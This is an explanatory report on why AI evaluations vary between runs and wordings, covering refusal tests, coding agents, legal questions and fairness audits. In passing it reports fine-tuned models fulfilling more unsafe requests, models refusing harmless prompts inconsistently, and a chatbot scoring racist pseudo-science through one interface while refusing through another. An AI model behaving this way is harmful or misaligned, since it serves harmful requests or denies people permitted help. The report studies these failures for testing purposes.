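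They also repeated the fine-tuning with five different seeds. In one group, five Llama models trained on the same data in the same way scored from 0.73 to 0.82. With 440 requests, repeat-run noise alone would spread five scores from a single model over less than five points on average, so the retraining probably caused much of the nine-point range.

For compliance, a company therefore has to test the fine-tuned model it releases. A good score for the original model isn't enough, because fine-tuning made both of these open models fulfil many more unsafe requests. A good score for last month's version isn't enough either, even if the company trained the new one with the same data and settings.

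### Steady averages and unsteady items

On a long test, the overall score can stay stable between runs even when many individual results change, because some items flip from pass to fail while others flip the opposite way. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times. The model's overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs. But of the 32 test items, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

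*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found the same pattern in refusals at temperature zero. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the grader's verdicts flipped between runs, and the flips in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other. Even so, one of the study's main measures varied by 0.01 to 0.06 across four to eight repeats per model, so a difference of 0.03 between two models on that measure could be noise.

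A few items often cause most of the variation between runs. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) repeated 29 scientific prediction tasks five times with a model setting called Astra Max, and four of the tasks produced 71% of the variation. When so few tasks produce most of the variation, a tester can learn more by repeating those tasks than by repeating the whole set.

Average scores can also vary between runs, though. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a tool that rates a model's safety from 0 to 100. For models with their safeguards intact, the score from one run typically differed by 8.3 points from the score based on ten runs. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points, partly because those nine were among the ten. The tool's developers want it to detect differences of 5 to 20 points between models, so anyone relying on a single run could miss a difference at the low end of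 that range or report one that doesn't exist.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the largest of these studies, tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 programming tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each task is to repair a real fault in published software, and automated tests check the repair.

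The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold solved from 28.8% to 32.4% of the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, as Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting with the other scaffold.

Agents can vary this much because an early difference affects everything that follows. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how a web program splits lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

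Results for single tasks varied far more than the averages. With its better scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. But it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs and only 15.5% in all five, so about 37% of tasks had mixed results.

### Tests of newer models

Larsen's models are small, and the models in the stress tests are now old. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides some evidence about larger and more recent ones. In August 2026, Jordan gave six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7,664 prompts from public test collections at their normal settings. Jordan then ran each prompt that a model had refused four more times, except for the openly harmful ones.

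The retest ran about 4,500 pairs of model and prompt four more times each. In 399 pairs (about 9%), the model refused in at least one of the four new runs and didn't refuse in at least one other. A label counted only if two graders agreed on it. The true share of unstable refusals is somewhat higher, because a pair didn't count as mixed if the model refused the first time and then answered all four times. Most of these prompts were harmless or merely controversial, so the result is better evidence about unnecessary refusals than about dangerous answers.

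*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured the share of attack scenarios in which an agent failed at least once, and found that it rose for every model as the researchers added runs. More runs can never lower this share, but it would have stayed flat if each agent had always failed in the same scenarios. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) attacked coding agents four times per task and warns that four safe results don't prove an agent will always be safe. By the calculation for clean tests, four safe results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

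Repeating a test can also give false confidence if every run uses the same route to the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chatbots to score a piece of racist pseudo-science. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website but gave a score of 25 every time through the developer interface. Either set of runs alone would have looked perfectly reliable. At temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in some runs and gave a score of about 17 in others.

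### What one run can support

One run is often enough to estimate an average over many items. In a pass-or-fail test with n prompts, the run-to-run standard deviation of the average is at most 50/√n percentage points if each prompt's result varies independently of the others. This limit is 5 points for 100 prompts and 1 point for 2,500. The standard deviation is smaller if most prompts nearly always pass. A single run of Larsen's 876 requests would estimate Llama's 5.9% compliance rate to within about 1.6 points, 95% of the time.

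The estimate applies only to those prompts, that grader and those settings, and more runs wouldn't change that. For programming tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) therefore recommends a pilot of two or three runs and then, in most cases, spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

One run can also show a large difference between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design, running each prompt five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for one model to 94.6% for another. With 141 prompts, chance variation between runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points at most, so a single run would easily have separated the models with the lowest and highest rates.

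A narrow lead, by contrast, may be due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so if two companies each ran the same agent once, their scores would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent, compared with 36 for a 1-point improvement and two for a 5-point improvement. One run each is therefore very weak evidence that a supplier's agent is safer than a rival's by a point or two.

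A single run is weakest as evidence that a particular prompt is safe. After one acceptable answer, the 95% upper confidence bound on that prompt's failure rate is 95%. One bad answer is much stronger evidence. If a model gives usable weapon instructions once, and a careful reader confirms it, the tester has proved that the model can fail this way but needs more runs to find out how often.

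## Whether rephrased questions should count as the same test

Customers ask for the same thing in many different words, and a test with one fixed wording covers only the few who use it. Deterministic decoding doesn't solve this problem, because a rephrased question is a different input and may get a different answer.

Suppose a bank charges for early repayment and its chatbot runs deterministically. One customer asks "Is there a charge for repaying my loan early?" and the chatbot correctly answers yes. Another asks "Can I repay my loan early without a charge?" and the chatbot also answers yes, which is wrong. A tester who repeats the first question a thousand times will get a thousand correct answers, while everyone who uses the second wording gets the wrong answer. The test result is even weaker evidence if the developer knows the test wording, because the developer can adjust the system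 until that one prompt passes.

Answers change with the wording even without random sampling. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero. They gave a model 300 questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each question, and people graded the answers. A template is the set of instructions around a question, such as how to label the options. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. The figure was 48% for graduate-level science questions. Rounding differences in hosted models may explain a few of these changes, but the science questions went to Gemma 2, an open-weight model.

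### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

Hua and colleagues still find their results reassuring. They argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from rigid grading. In log-likelihood scoring, for example, the tester counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, rather than reading an answer the model wrote. Other tests use a program that looks for the answer in a fixed format. If new instructions lead a model to write a correct answer in a different format, the program marks it wrong.

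They compared these methods with a language model as the grader, using seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's score under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, an ordinary program that could recognize equivalent formulas produced rankings about as steady as the language model's. So automatic grading works if it accepts every correct form of an answer.

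*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that log-likelihood scoring is also biased towards short, familiar phrases. The paper gave each answer option several wordings and scored the option by the most probable one. With a small model on the easier ARC questions, this changed 102 results from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. Some of the correct answers had originally scored highest partly because they were common terms, such as "mutualism".

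This is good evidence that average scores are steadier than people thought, but weaker evidence about single answers. Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge barely changed between templates, yet its answers to 14% of the questions in the human check switched between right and wrong. The changes mostly cancelled out, as they often do between repeated runs. Rankings were also less steady on harder material. On the graduate-level questions, the correlation for the four open-weight models was only 0.50, even with the language model as grader. Such graders are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two graders with two equivalent sets of instructions, and the majority verdict stayed the same on only eight of ten questions for one grader and seven for the other.

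In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in three styles and recorded each model's largest loss of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, GPT-5 lost 5.7, and the open-weight models lost at most 1.2. All eight models lost more, between 6.5 and 9.4 points, from changes to single words, such as typos and extra spaces. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings.

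Apart from GPT-5's, these results fit Hua and colleagues' view of rephrasing fairly well. But Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. Real users also write in a hurry or in their second language, and the typo results suggest that this matters. Romanou and colleagues attribute over a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results to changes in the prompt. They acknowledge this is an upper limit, because they ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

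A different view is that models become consistent once they have mastered a task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 examples from each of six datasets. They presented each example in 24 ways, mixing rephrasings with changes of temperature and random noise, and counted a model as consistent on an example only if all 24 outputs agreed. Accuracy explained 92% of the variation in consistency. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, they were 95–97% accurate and consistent on 81–94% of reviews. If their errors had been scattered at random, they would have been consistent on only 33–54%.

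Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness. Their finding helps explain why studies with hard benchmarks find so much instability, but even on the easy film reviews, at least one of the 24 outputs differed for 6–19% of examples. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were one point apart in accuracy on a reading test, but the larger was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well robots do a task and found that some were more accurate on average but changed their verdicts more often when the instructions changed.

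Tests of behaviour also give fairly steady averages. *PersistBench* (2026) studies how models misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing it into an unrelated conversation. It rephrased 50 samples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate on that problem went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. A company may therefore get a reasonable estimate of an average failure rate from one wording per item, if the grading is fair and the wording resembles what customers write. It can't use the same test to show that a particular request is safe however people word it.

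### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of very easy questions that Google DeepMind launched in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt.

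The main score, family pass^4, is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The top five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. All of the top five scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once.

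DeepMind ran each prompt six times, so the family score is presumably an estimate of the chance that 16 answers would all be right. If DeepMind used the usual formula for pass^k, one wrong answer out of 24 would cut a family's score to one third. GPT-6.2 Astra did well by this standard. It got 97.8% of single attempts right, and if its errors had been spread randomly across families, it would have passed only about 70% of them. Its errors must have been concentrated in a fairly small number of families.

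The exam doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing. A model can fail a family of variants because it answers one prompt differently on the second attempt, even though the wording is the same. The variants also change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. If a variant shows different mugs, the correct number may be different too, so a model that gets one picture right and the other wrong has counted unreliably rather than contradicted itself. The families are more like parallel forms of a school exam than rephrasings of one question.

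The score also isn't a failure rate for everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed prompt, and they kept a seed only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures to look absurd, which they call "shock value". The questions aren't trivial for people either. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. People might also do badly if they needed 16 correct answers in a row.

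Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common kinds were misjudging positions or directions (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 79 of the 136 families, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with image tasks than with text. A company whose chatbot handles only text would need the results for the 57 text-only families, because the overall score could be quite misleading for its product.

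### When a new wording is a new request

Changing a single word in a question can also change the right answer. Suppose a parent writes, "My six-year-old has a cough. Would a spoonful of honey help?" A sensible answer is that it may well soothe the cough. If the parent writes "six-month-old" instead, the answer has to be no, because honey can cause botulism in babies under one. A model that said yes to both questions would be giving stable answers, but the second would be dangerous.

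| Change to the question about the six-year-old | Same request? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Is honey any good for my six-year-old's cough?" | Yes | Every relevant fact is the same |
| The same question with two spelling mistakes | Yes | The meaning is still clear |
| "My child has a cough. Would honey help?" | No | The child could be a baby, so the answer needs a warning |
| "I'm a nurse" added at the start | Mostly | The explanation can be more technical, but the advice is the same |
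| "and is struggling to breathe" added after "cough" | No | The child needs urgent help |

Researchers sometimes describe a change of facts as a change of wording. Lin's examples of models that fail after subtle rephrasing include an experiment on whether GPT-4 could work out what a person in a story believes. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time when an object was in a box, but its accuracy fell to zero when the object was on the box. Moving the object changes the facts, because an object on a box is in plain view and the person in the story would know about it. GPT-4 presumably kept giving the answer that was right for the closed box, so it would have scored full marks on a test that rewarded stability.

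Romanou and colleagues count a change to a question as preserving its meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. By this definition, adding a persona or an emotional phrase preserves the meaning. That is reasonable for the quizzes they used, since the capital of France is Paris whether a nurse or a frightened teenager asks. In a safety test, though, the right answer can depend on who is asking and what state they are in.

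A chatbot usually can't check a user's stated profession, so how much the claim should affect the answer depends on how much damage a liar could do with it. If someone who claims to be a pharmacist asks about the maximum dose of a common painkiller, a more detailed answer makes sense, and a false claim does little harm. But if claiming to be a chemist were enough to get instructions for making nerve gas, anyone could get them by lying. The model should refuse with or without the claim, so for that topic the two wordings count as the same request.

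Two requests can share most of their words but differ in intent. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts on the same topic, where one asks for facts or history and the other asks for something like propaganda or incitement. For example, a student may ask how wartime posters portrayed a minority, while someone else asks for a new poster in the same style. The model should help the student and refuse the other request, but a tester who treated the two as rephrasings of one question would wrongly record the different responses as a fault.

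Signs of distress also change the right response. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention self-harm to a chatbot are usually expressing distress, not asking for help to do harm. It distinguishes refusing harmful help from refusing to engage with the person. If someone asks about the daily limit for a medicine and adds that they see no reason to go on, a bare number and a flat refusal are both bad answers. Labeling answers only as "refuse" or "comply" doesn't distinguish a cold refusal from a reply that withholds the number and offers support.

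### How to show that two wordings are equivalent

Two wordings of a question can count as the same test under a rule if the same answers would be acceptable for both. The model can then phrase its answers differently, and whether the wordings are equivalent depends on what the rule protects. For example, adding "I'm a nurse" may make no difference under a rule about dangerous advice but matter under a rule about clear explanations.

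People who know the subject should judge independently whether each pair of wordings is equivalent, without seeing the model's answers. If they knew that a model had answered two wordings differently, they might decide that the wordings weren't equivalent, and excluding that pair would make the model look more stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) guarded against this by not using the tested models' answers to choose which rewrites to keep. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the study's 285 prompts once, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that either of two judges rejected, without trying to repair it. With the remaining 262, they found no statistically reliable change in the behaviour of four models.

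Language models can do some of the checking, but they need supervision. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the rephrasings and to judge them, so it could have missed the same problem twice. They also had three experts label samples of the changes most likely to affect meaning, such as typos and deleted words, and 99.8% of the cases the experts checked kept all the crucial information. That error rate is low, but it matters when answers rarely change. If a model changes its answer on 1% of pairs and 0.2% of pairs aren't equivalent, the faulty pairs could account for up to a fifth of the changes. A tester can have every pair with a changed answer rechecked, as long as the checkers also get some pairs with unchanged answers and don't know which are which.

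One rephrasing per item is enough for comparing averages but gives little information about any single request. If a tenth of a question's possible wordings produce a bad answer, a tester needs 29 rephrasings for a 95% chance of finding the problem. This assumes the tester picks wordings at random from those people use. Twenty-nine rewrites by one language model would probably be too similar to meet that assumption.

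A tester can also search for wordings that make a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates rephrasings to probe models for factual errors and counts a failure only if the new question is equivalent to the original. For many questions that models had answered correctly, at least one of five rephrasings led to a wrong answer, even with stronger models. Such a search can find faults for a company to repair, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will run into them.

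The tester should also repeat the original wording, to separate the effect of rephrasing from ordinary variation. Running the original ten times and each of ten rephrasings once would give a rough comparison. If the result changes about as often in both sets, averaged over many items, rephrasing probably adds little variation.

The tester should then report results for each rephrasing or type of change, because an average can hide one bad wording just as it can hide one bad scenario. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points overall, but only 0.4 points from rephrasing and 6.5 from damage to individual words.

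### Who should write the rephrasings

A company shouldn't write the rephrasings for its own compliance test, because it could choose mild ones or train its model on them. But it has the best source of realistic wordings, its customers' messages. An independent tester could draw a random sample of those messages, remove personal details, and ask specialists to decide which ones make the same request. For medical questions, a pharmacist or doctor would notice a missing age or dose that a general reader might overlook.

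Keeping most of a test's prompts secret makes the test harder to train for. DeepMind has published only 112 of its exam's 544 prompts. It is also running a public competition until December 15, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that models still get wrong. The competition brings in wordings that a small team wouldn't think of. But people will submit the ones that cause failures, so a tester should keep them separate from a random sample.

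Secrecy makes it harder for a company to dispute a bad result. The tester could publish the rules for equivalence with some examples, and let the company see and challenge the pairs it failed. The tester would then have to replace those pairs before the next test.

The set should also include pairs of questions that need different answers, such as one about a six-year-old and one about a six-month-old. Without them, a chatbot that told every parent to ask a doctor could get a perfect score for consistency but be useless to someone whose child has an ordinary cough.

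## Whether variation between runs is unfair to the people affected

If an office uses a model to decide who gets a benefit, a low failure rate is little comfort to someone the model wrongly turned down, especially if a second run would have accepted the same form. Variation between runs raises the questions of whether a person's outcome should depend on chance and whether the model treats one group worse than another. Either problem can occur without the other, and some ways of reducing the role of chance widen the gap between groups.

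### Legal questions asked many times

James Shull, a judge in Virginia, settled a hard child custody case by tossing a coin, and the state's Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) liken language models to him. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and used OpenAI's o1 model to reduce each case to its facts and the best arguments for both sides, and to change the names. They then had three other models choose which side should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero.

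Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are now old. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, an unusually large share of the unstable cases had only one or two answers out of 20 that differed from the rest. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, because the answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. A model can therefore produce a sound argument for whichever answer it gives, and a losing party who reads the reasons won't see that chance played a part.

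Stability didn't make the models agree more with the courts. Claude 3.5 agreed with the real court's decision 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o, which was unstable on four times as many cases. Both rates are close to chance, though cases that split the judges are hard to predict from a five-paragraph summary.

National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarizes a study of about 12,000 tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The study ran each legal task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make the answers as consistent as possible. The table shows the range across the four models.

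| Type of task | Consistency on complex tasks | Consistency on simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research (finding authorities) | below 26% | 21–75% |

An answer counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so 17% consistency doesn't mean clients would hear opposite verdicts the other 83% of the time. Consistency in outcomes alone would be higher. Even on the simpler tasks, though, the best model's conclusion didn't match in roughly one attempt in fifteen.

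Even on multiple-choice questions, models have sometimes changed their answers. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on questions from the American bar exam. It asked each question twice in each of six trials over 30 days and calculated a Test-Retest Consistency Score, the share of identical responses. GPT-4 scored a perfect 1.00 on some legal questions but changed its answer on others. In one, the police ask a murder suspect's aunt where they could find firearms, and she fetches a pistol from the bedroom. GPT-4 first said, correctly, that the suspect couldn't have the indictment thrown out, because the aunt was a private citizen. On its second attempt, it said that he could, because she had acted as an agent of the police.

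GPT-4's ICC across all the legal questions was 0.42, which Alsagheer and colleagues interpret as weak reasoning across related questions. That interpretation seems too strong, since an ICC also falls when the items hardly differ. The models ran at their default settings, and an unannounced update during the month could have changed some answers.

Newer models can do much better when the law gives a clear answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a hypothetical case about a passenger badly hurt in a car crash. Her pain and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped damages for such losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap, and the model had to decide which state's law applied. A court in Wyoming must use the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"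 to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both parties lived.

Posner and Saran ran eight versions of the case 25 times each, at a temperature of 1. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the older GPT-4o got 90% right. Twenty-five identical answers to one version are still consistent with an error rate of up to 11% on that version, but the newer models are a big improvement over GPT-4o.

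It doesn't contradict Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who deliberately chose cases on which judges had disagreed. Suzuki's tests in October 2026 showed that newer models have not, in general, stopped varying between runs.

### How much people disagree

A model should be compared with real judges, who are not perfectly consistent either. Posner and Saran took their case from an earlier experiment in which 61 US federal judges reached the legally correct result only 52% of the time. With $500,000 at stake, the passenger would have had good reason to care which judge she got. However, the judges had only 50 minutes, and Posner and Saran think the South Dakota standard may allow more than one answer, so some of the "errors" may have been legitimate judgment.

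Other comparisons also show wide disagreement. National Law Review cites research finding that the average sentences of two typical federal judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three of the leading models. On ten of the essays, the examiners agreed as well as the models did. Their lower overall agreement came from one question, where the rules didn't say how to mark a correct answer that left out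 the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2.

None of the 26 models consistently graded like the strict examiner. This is mostly good for candidates, because their marks no longer depend on who grades the paper. But if the strict reading is better, every model is wrong in the same direction, and their agreement hides the error. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also found much more disagreement among people than among models on legal questions.

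Most of these figures compare different people, while repeated runs compare a model with itself. The closest human equivalent would be one judge deciding the same case twice without remembering it, which is hard to arrange. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites studies in which people agreed with one another 81% and 66% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. The fair comparison for these rates is the 76% agreement between different model graders, which falls between them.

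The National Law Review argues that human inconsistency follows patterns, such as a judge's politics, and so differs in kind from a model's, which is random noise. *Generative Gap Filling* cites several works on human judgment, including the book *Noise* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which surveys unwanted variation in professional decisions. One study found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

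A football result is no better a reason for a longer sentence than a random seed. The pattern makes the problem easier to find, but it doesn't make the sentence any fairer to the teenager sentenced that week. Models can also show patterns. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived.

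Variation between a model's runs is easier to tolerate in hard cases, where two careful judges might also disagree. Human error is a poor excuse for it in easy cases, such as when the law entitles someone to a benefit. A run that refuses the benefit is wrong, even if a tired official would often have made the same mistake.

### Two groups with the same selection rate

Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, it accepts the same 50 people in every run and rejects the other 50. In group B, each person has a 50% chance of being accepted in every run. The table shows the results for each group, with and without two remedies that a company might try.

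| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Number accepted in a single run, 96% of the time | 50 | 40 to 60 |
| People on whom two runs agree, on average | 100 | 50 |
| Accepted if everyone rejected gets a second run | 50 | 75 |
| Sent to a person if three runs disagree | 0 | 75 |

Each person in group A would get the same decision on every run, while the decision for each person in group B depends on chance. Unlike participants in a declared lottery, the people in group B have not been told this. The model would still look fair to anyone who compared only average selection rates.

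Group B isn't necessarily worse off. Suppose half of each group is qualified. If the model always accepts the qualified half of group A, it rejects no qualified people there, while in group B it rejects 25 of the 50 on average. But if it always accepts the unqualified half of group A, it rejects all 50 of that group's qualified people every time, and qualified people in group B are better off. Repeated runs look the same in both cases, so they can show that the model is less consistent for group B but not which group it treats worse.

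Group B resembles the agent tests whose totals stayed steady while individual results changed. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged comparison of chatbots, the total was also stable, but 21.2% of the results for individual prompts changed.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied a similar problem in classifiers, simpler programs that sort people into categories. One of their datasets, COMPAS, is used to predict whether someone will commit another crime. They trained 101 classifiers of the same type on different random samples of the data and measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the classifiers agree about a person. If B₀ of B classifiers predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", self-consistency is 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)). In the example above, self-consistency would be 1 for everyone in group A and about 0.5 for everyone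 in group B.

About half of the people in the COMPAS test had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended almost entirely on which classifier the developer happened to train. The average gaps in error rates between the two racial groups were fairly small, and their self-consistency was about the same. In another common dataset, Old Adult, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

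This variation comes from training, while a language model's outputs vary between runs because of sampling and rounding. Each trained classifier gives the same answer every time, so chance affects a person's result only during training, and rerunning the classifier can't reveal that effect. A language model can have both kinds of variation, as the fine-tuned models in Fraser and colleagues' study did.

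Cooper and colleagues also found that most of the unfairness between groups in these datasets disappeared when they averaged over many classifiers. Earlier researchers tested only a few, so they may have mistaken random variation in training for bias. This is a serious warning about how researchers measure fairness, but it is less reassuring for the public. A company judges applicants with a single classifier, and if that one happens to disadvantage a group, it will do so for as long as the company uses it.

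### Repeated runs in a bias audit

A single run is a weak basis for comparing groups. In the example, the same number of people are accepted from each group on average, but the numbers differ by at least five in about 37% of runs, and the next run could reverse the gap. Averaging 20 runs reduces the standard deviation of group B's selection rate from 5 percentage points to about 1.

Auditors often look for bias by changing only the details that suggest a person's sex or ethnicity. *HALF* (2025) did this with résumés and found that the decision flipped in 9.1% of cases for Claude 4 and in 37% for a small Llama model. To interpret these rates, an auditor also has to know how often the decision flips when nothing changes. If an identical résumé gets a different decision 8% of the time, a flip rate of 9.1% is very weak evidence of discrimination. The auditor also has to check the direction of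 the flips, because a group's selection rate stays the same if flips help it as often as they hurt it.

A model that rejects qualified women in 30% of runs and equally qualified men in 20% disadvantages women, even though it has no settled answer about any applicant. Jared Moore, a researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, argues that one can't really call a model biased if its answers change when someone rephrases or translates the question. That makes sense if bias means a settled attitude, but a model can disadvantage a group without one.

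Auditors also should not count repeated runs as extra people. Suppose an audit runs 50 résumés from each group 20 times each, for 1,000 decisions per group, and the model accepts 55% from one group and 50% from the other. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the five-point gap would be statistically significant. But runs of the same résumé tend to agree. With an ICC of 0.69, as in the earlier example with ten prompts, 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. The standard error is then about 8.4 points, and the gap could easily be due to which résumés the auditor picked.

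Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) address repeated prompting in *Establishing best practices in large language model research* with multilevel analysis, a family of statistical methods that separates variation among items from variation among repeats of one item. Posner and Saran likewise accept that their 200 runs are more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 200 judges.

As with programming tests, an auditor therefore usually learns more from new résumés than from many repeats of the same ones. Repeats help more when the auditor compares two versions of a résumé that differ only in the name, because differences among applicants cancel out and noise between runs makes up more of the remaining variation.

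### Voting, human review and second runs

A majority vote over several runs works well for people whose cases the model usually gets right, but it doesn't help someone whose chance of a correct decision is exactly 50%, because that chance is still 50% after any odd number of runs. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that split evenly, and suggest that the system should decline to decide such cases.

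Voting makes decisions more stable, but it also strengthens whatever tendency the model already has, right or wrong, so it can make discrimination worse. Suppose that on each run, a model has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting each qualified applicant from one group and a 60% chance for each from another. With a single run, the gap in rejection rates is 20 points. With a majority vote over 11 runs, the rates become about 25% and 75%, so the gap grows to about 50 points.

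*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) warns that voting isn't a general way to make model graders more reliable, because the voters' errors are correlated. If a model misreads a form in one run, it will often misread it in the next. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) suggests using test runs to choose between a single call and a vote. On 120 new items, the strategy chosen this way did better than the alternative. A company could do the same if it knows the right answers for its test cases and checks each group separately.

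Another remedy is to send a case to a person whenever the runs disagree, since disagreement is a reasonable sign that the model is unsure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer meets a marking criterion. Over five passes in one test, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the answer-criterion pairs. All of these pairs had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the range where the model is least certain.

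Sending only the cases where the answer changes between runs to human reviewers would miss those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. With only a few runs, it would also miss many cases that the model gets wrong only occasionally. Reviewers are inconsistent too, and on a case as close as those in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, a reviewer may find both of the model's answers sound and have to choose between them.

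One group can also get more human review than another. In the example, three runs would send 75 people from group B to a reviewer and nobody from group A, so people in group A whom the model wrongly rejects every time would never get a human decision. Cooper and colleagues found something similar with Old Adult, where their system declined to decide more often for men. They argue that this is better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate decisions. That's probably right if review is quick and careful, but less so if it means waiting three months for a benefit.

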